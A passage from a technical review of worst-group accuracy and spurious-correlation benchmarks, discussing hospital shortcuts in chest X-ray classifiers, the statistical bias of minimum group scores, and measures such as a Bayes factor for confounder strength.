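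To see when the hospital becomes a shortcut, they drew five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Pneumonia made up 5% of every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed. The Indiana images served as an outside test:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
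| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The X-rays carried hospital-specific marks in all five sets. When the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, these marks did no visible harm, and the network scored about as well in Indiana as on the familiar hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score rose on the familiar hospitals and fell in Indiana. The same two sources produced a pure source shift in the middle row and a confounder shift in the others. The Indiana scores are imprecise because those data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had the higher rate.

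Data sources can differ even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatients from emergency patients perfectly, partly because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% among emergency patients. Labels can also differ by source. The labelling method for the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia more liberally than the methods for the other two sources, so part of the difference in rates between sources may reflect how people wrote and read reports.

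CXRMultisite, the two-hospital benchmark of Yang and colleagues, has an extreme version of this correlation. Its largest group has 299,089 training images and its smallest has 574. Given the 90% rule used to construct the dataset, these must be the patients without and with pneumonia, respectively, at the hospital that supplies most of the healthy patients. The odds against pneumonia are 521 to 1 at that hospital, but only about 6 to 1 at the other. In Waterbirds, the odds against "waterbird" on a land background are 62 to 1. Published scores for CXRMultisite disagree, so these counts are firmer evidence that it belongs with the confounder benchmarks, even though its data come from two sources.

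### Adding a second hospital

Both cases involve unusually large differences in disease rates, some of them deliberate. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary combinations of public data, using four collections of chest X-rays and nine yes-or-no labels. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on both collections. The groups were the patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

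The second network had lower worst-group accuracy than the first in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it was trained on data from both test hospitals. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%.

To test whether the hospital shortcut caused the losses, the study divided the test patients according to whether the shortcut would help. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the shortcut is right about sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases with a loss, accuracy rose on the patients for whom the shortcut works and fell on the others. This is fairly good evidence that the shortcut was responsible, because a general tendency to predict "healthy" more often would have raised accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals.

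A linear classifier fitted to the features of a network trained to detect disease could identify any of the four hospitals almost perfectly, even when the network had been trained on data from only one of them. Even a network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image identified the correct hospital 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Adding data from another hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is comparatively easy to see, but often lowered worst-group accuracy for pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to rely on which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to recognize. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia, so many of these comparisons are between two poor classifiers. Using worst-group accuracy to decide when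 to stop training might have improved these scores.

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, which supports the view that the correlation caused the harm. But training on the balanced pair beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those cases. Balancing hurt performance in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded useful data. It helped most when the two hospitals had very different disease rates.

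## Why worst-group scores are hard to compare across kinds of shift

With CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary adapter, worst-group accuracy was 60.8% on Waterbirds (confounder shift), 68.8% on CIFAR-10.02 (data-source shift) and 70.7% on Living-17 (subclass shift). These scores aren't enough to rank the three kinds of shift by difficulty, because the benchmarks also differ in the number and size of their groups, how skewed their training data are, and how hard their classes are to tell apart.

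### The lowest of many noisy scores

A group's measured accuracy depends partly on which test images the benchmark happens to contain. The minimum tends to pick out a group that was unlucky as well as difficult, so on average it falls below the true minimum. Suppose $G$ groups have $n$ test images each and the same true accuracy, and let $X$ be the number of correct answers in one group. The expected worst score is then

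$$\mathbb{E}[\text{worst score}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(X \ge k)^{G}.$$

Each probability is at most 1, so raising it to a higher power $G$ lowers the sum. Smaller groups also lower the expected score, because their accuracies vary more.

The table applies this reasoning to a classifier whose true accuracy is 95% on every group, assuming that the 2,000 test images in CIFAR-10.2 are split equally among its ten classes.

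| Benchmark | Groups | Test images per group | Expected worst score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 642 (two groups), 2,255 (two groups) | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 20 | 200 (ten groups), 1,000 (ten groups) | 92.5 |
| Living-17 | 68 | 50 | 86.5 |

A perfectly even classifier would therefore appear to have an accuracy gap of 8.5 points on Living-17 and less than one point on Waterbirds.

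For the ResNet-50 adapter, Zhang and Ré report gaps of 35.2 points on Waterbirds, 23.3 on Living-17 and 17.2 on CIFAR-10.02. At the adapter's average accuracies, chance alone would produce gaps of roughly 0.6, 9 and 4 points. The bias is usually smaller when true accuracies differ, because fewer groups are likely to score lowest by chance, so subtracting these figures from the reported gaps would usually correct too much. Still, noise could account for a good part of the Living-17 gap and almost none of the Waterbirds gap, so allowing for it here makes the confounder look worse by comparison.

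Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, isolated the effect of the number of groups. They compared 22 automatically optimized prompts for a language model with the original prompt on 4,991 MultiNLI test examples. Without groups, 17 of the 22 were significantly better. They then split the same examples at random into more and more groups and compared worst-group scores. With ten groups, none of the gains was significant. The predictions and the average size of the differences had not changed, but the confidence intervals had widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups.

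Noise also affects which group is worst. On CivilComments, the lowest-scoring group stayed lowest in fewer than half of Marchenko and Somov's resamples of the test data. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) points out that even with only four groups, the minimum of noisy scores is below their mean.

Other measures of inequality have a similar bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups overstate them, especially when some groups are small. For the variance of group accuracies, the bias has a simple form. If $\mu_k$ is the true accuracy of group $k$, $Y_k$ its measured accuracy and $\sigma_k^2$ the sampling variance of that measurement, then for $G$ groups

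$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \sigma_k^2.$$

In the Living-17 example above, the second term alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points between subclasses. Estimating this term and subtracting it makes the variance easier to compare across benchmarks than the minimum. In a test on census data, Lum and colleagues found that group differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after correction.

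### Skewed training data and hard classes

Differences in group imbalance also make the scores hard to compare. By Zhang and Ré's counts, the largest group in a class is 9 to 19 times the size of the smallest in Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10.02, while Living-17 is nearly balanced. Zhang and Ré say that relative group size, the type of shift and the choice of classifier all influence how much training improves group robustness. Because only one of the four benchmarks is nearly balanced, their results can't separate the effect of group size from that of the type of shift.

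In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) varied imbalance while keeping the kind of shift fixed. They redrew photographs in 20 visual styles, such as "aurora" or "fauvism painting", and paired each class with one dominant style in training. Every other combination of class and style kept only a fraction $\mu$ of its images. When they lowered $\mu$ from 20% to 5%, worst-group accuracy fell sharply for all seven training methods, and their ranking changed. A score on a confounder benchmark therefore depends partly on the ratio its designers chose.

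However, the two factors can't be fully separated. If every combination of bird and background were equally common, the background would no longer predict the bird, and Waterbirds would not have a confounder. Subclass shift doesn't require unequal groups, so a fair comparison would have to make the subclasses of Living-17 as unequal as the groups in Waterbirds. The closest test so far is Sohoni and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, where rarity did little harm but the task was much easier.

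Some classes are also hard whatever the group. The accuracy gap for a group $g$ in class $y$ has two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{avg}} - \text{acc}_g = (\text{acc}_{\text{avg}} - \text{acc}_y) + (\text{acc}_y - \text{acc}_g).$$

Only the second part concerns differences between groups that share a label. If a network mistakes a third of all wolves for another animal, it may score about 67% on each kind of wolf. One of those kinds will probably be the worst group, even though the network is about equally accurate on all of them. A benchmark with 17 classes is also more likely to include a difficult class than a benchmark with two.

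The number of classes also changes what a low score means. Zero-shot classification with ResNet-50 got 6.0% on the worst subclass of Living-17, about the 5.9% expected from random guessing among 17 classes. The linear probe's worst-group score of 7.9% on Waterbirds is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so something in those images must have led it to the wrong class.

### A measure of what the confounder contributes

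*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tries to measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation. It argues that the amount depends on how strongly the attribute and label are linked, how easily a model can detect the attribute, and how hard the label itself is to learn. Mutual information measures only the first.

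Their alternative is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data. One model, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, has ordinary training. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, has the same architecture but gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalizes use of the shortcut. If $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the inputs and true labels of the worst group in the test set, then

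$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$K$ is high when reweighting makes the worst group's true labels much more probable, and near zero when it makes little difference.

Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered datasets. Strengthening the correlation raised $K$ in both Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, adding noise to the birds also raised it, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it, since a network can't use a background it can't recognize. Random errors in the attribute labels made $K$ less reliable.

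They also built two new datasets with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural ones. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a linear classifier on pretrained features could not detect better than chance. The table lists $K$ for these and the other image benchmarks based on photographs, with the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups and the worst-group accuracy of the best method. ($K$ depends on the model, so values for text benchmarks are not comparable.)

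| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups, ERM | Best worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 87.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 90.5 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 91.8 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 37.8 |

Animals vs. Plants is the most useful row for separating the effect of a confounder from that of group imbalance. Its groups are as unequal in size as those of Waterbirds, but the spread in accuracy across them is only about half as large. This suggests that a visible shortcut widens the spread beyond what imbalance alone would, although the two datasets also pose different tasks.

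NICO++ has the lowest $K$ and by far the lowest accuracy, so a benchmark can be very hard for reasons unrelated to a spurious correlation. $K$ measures the part of the difficulty that reweighting can remove, so it can't be used to rank the three kinds of shift by overall difficulty. In the balanced version of Living-17, for example, all groups have nearly the same weight, so the two models would be almost identical and $K$ would be close to zero however many apes they misclassified.

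The ranking of training methods also varies between benchmarks. Bell and colleagues compared scores published by Yang and colleagues and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues would expect some variation, since methods should rank similarly on benchmarks with similar values of $K$ but not necessarily on others.

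But part of this disagreement may be noise, because the worst group of NICO++ probably has only a few test images. DFR scored highest on NICO++ in Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, so the ranking also depends on the set-up.

Choosing a method by its performance on the benchmark with the closest $K$ gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. Most improvements were below two points.

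### Slow shortcuts, more groups and more classes

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, found that difficulty can vary even within confounder shift. They built SpuCoSun, a dataset of scenes that a network has to classify as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. In training, 98.5% of the scenes in each class contain a matching kind of object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. In the "fast" version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the "slow" version, it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn the link between object and class.

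The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, three methods that guess the groups from an early version of the network, and two that use the true group labels.

| Method | Slow shortcut | Fast shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| JTT (guessed groups) | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| SPARE (guessed groups) | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| EIIL (guessed groups) | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| Group balancing (true groups) | 69.9 | 64.4 |
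| PDE (true groups) | 67.6 | 66.0 |

Although the two versions have the same scenes, group sizes and number of groups, the fast shortcut is harder for ERM and the slow one is harder for JTT and SPARE. Methods that guess groups, as these two do, need the network to rely almost entirely on the shortcut early in training, so that its mistakes reveal the minority examples. When the shortcut is slow, the network already uses some core features at that stage, and these methods put more minority examples in the wrong group.

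Joshi and colleagues also compared five datasets with different numbers of groups. The accuracy gap, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and up to 18 with sixteen. They suggest that it is harder to find settings that suit every minority group when there are more of them. They acknowledge that a controlled experiment is impossible, since changing the number of groups or classes changes other properties of the data. In SpuCoSun, the dataset with sixteen groups, the majority groups also make up a larger share of their classes than in the other four datasets.

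Some of the increase is probably the statistical effect described above. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If all sixteen groups had a true accuracy of 78%, the worst would typically score 4 to 5 points below the average by chance. PDE's gap on this dataset is 10.1 points, so chance could account for a large part of it.

Having more classes can create a trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but UrbanCars has two classes and SpuCoAnimals has four. Methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy on SpuCoAnimals, while the two measures were almost unrelated on UrbanCars.

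Mussard and colleagues increased the number of classes and the number of styles together, from two of each to twelve, which makes 144 groups. On their texture and aircraft datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero, though average accuracy stayed fairly high. At twelve classes, none of the methods without group labels was significantly better than ERM. They suggest that greater diversity naturally reduces reliance on shortcuts, but they also note that scores on the hardest datasets may have been too low to tell the methods apart.

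### Predicting failure without labels

Another way to compare the kinds of shift is by how predictable the failures are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten algorithms that try to predict a trained model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, for example from its confidence or its agreement with other models. For each of 29 datasets, it measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across many models, where 1 means that the algorithm ranked the models correctly. The worst group was fixed in advance, so this comparison avoids taking a minimum over noisy scores.

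Prediction mostly failed on the worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. Networks that associate blond hair with women, for example, tend to be confidently wrong about blond men. Yu and colleagues then tried single categories from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They used only the five algorithms that work when all the test images share a label. For a fair comparison, these are the average correlations of the same five algorithms throughout:

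| Test data | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| PACS, single categories | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 | 0.66 and 0.65 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.29 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.26 |
| CheXpert, worst group | −0.50 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. The PACS result supports this by showing that testing on a single category doesn't by itself make prediction fail. But these categories are whole classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about subclasses such as gibbons and gorillas. Results for source shift are mixed. Prediction can fail after a change of hospital, as Camelyon17 shows, but it works fairly well on the CIFAR-10 replicas.

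### What worst-group accuracy is still good for

Worst-group accuracy is still a reasonable measure of harm. If a diagnostic system misses a disease in 40% of the patients in one group, those patients are harmed whether the cause is a confounder, a rare subclass or a different scanner. An average over groups could hide that failure. Yang and colleagues write that the metric "faithfully assesses worst-group performance", though they recommend also reporting other metrics. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups to reduce noise would remove people who may already be poorly served.

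However, this defence applies only to true accuracy. The 8.5-point gap in the Living-17 example comes entirely from the choice of test images, so it harms nobody. More test data for small groups would reduce such errors, and confidence intervals would at least show their size.

Comparing two classifiers on one benchmark is safer than comparing two benchmarks, because the groups and test examples are the same, but the worst-group score can still mislead. In one of Marchenko and Somov's tests, a new prompt raised accuracy on toxic comments in Amharic, initially the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, because German had become the worst language. They therefore recommend also reporting the change for the initially worst group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) similarly reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, a group that stays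 the same whatever method is tested.
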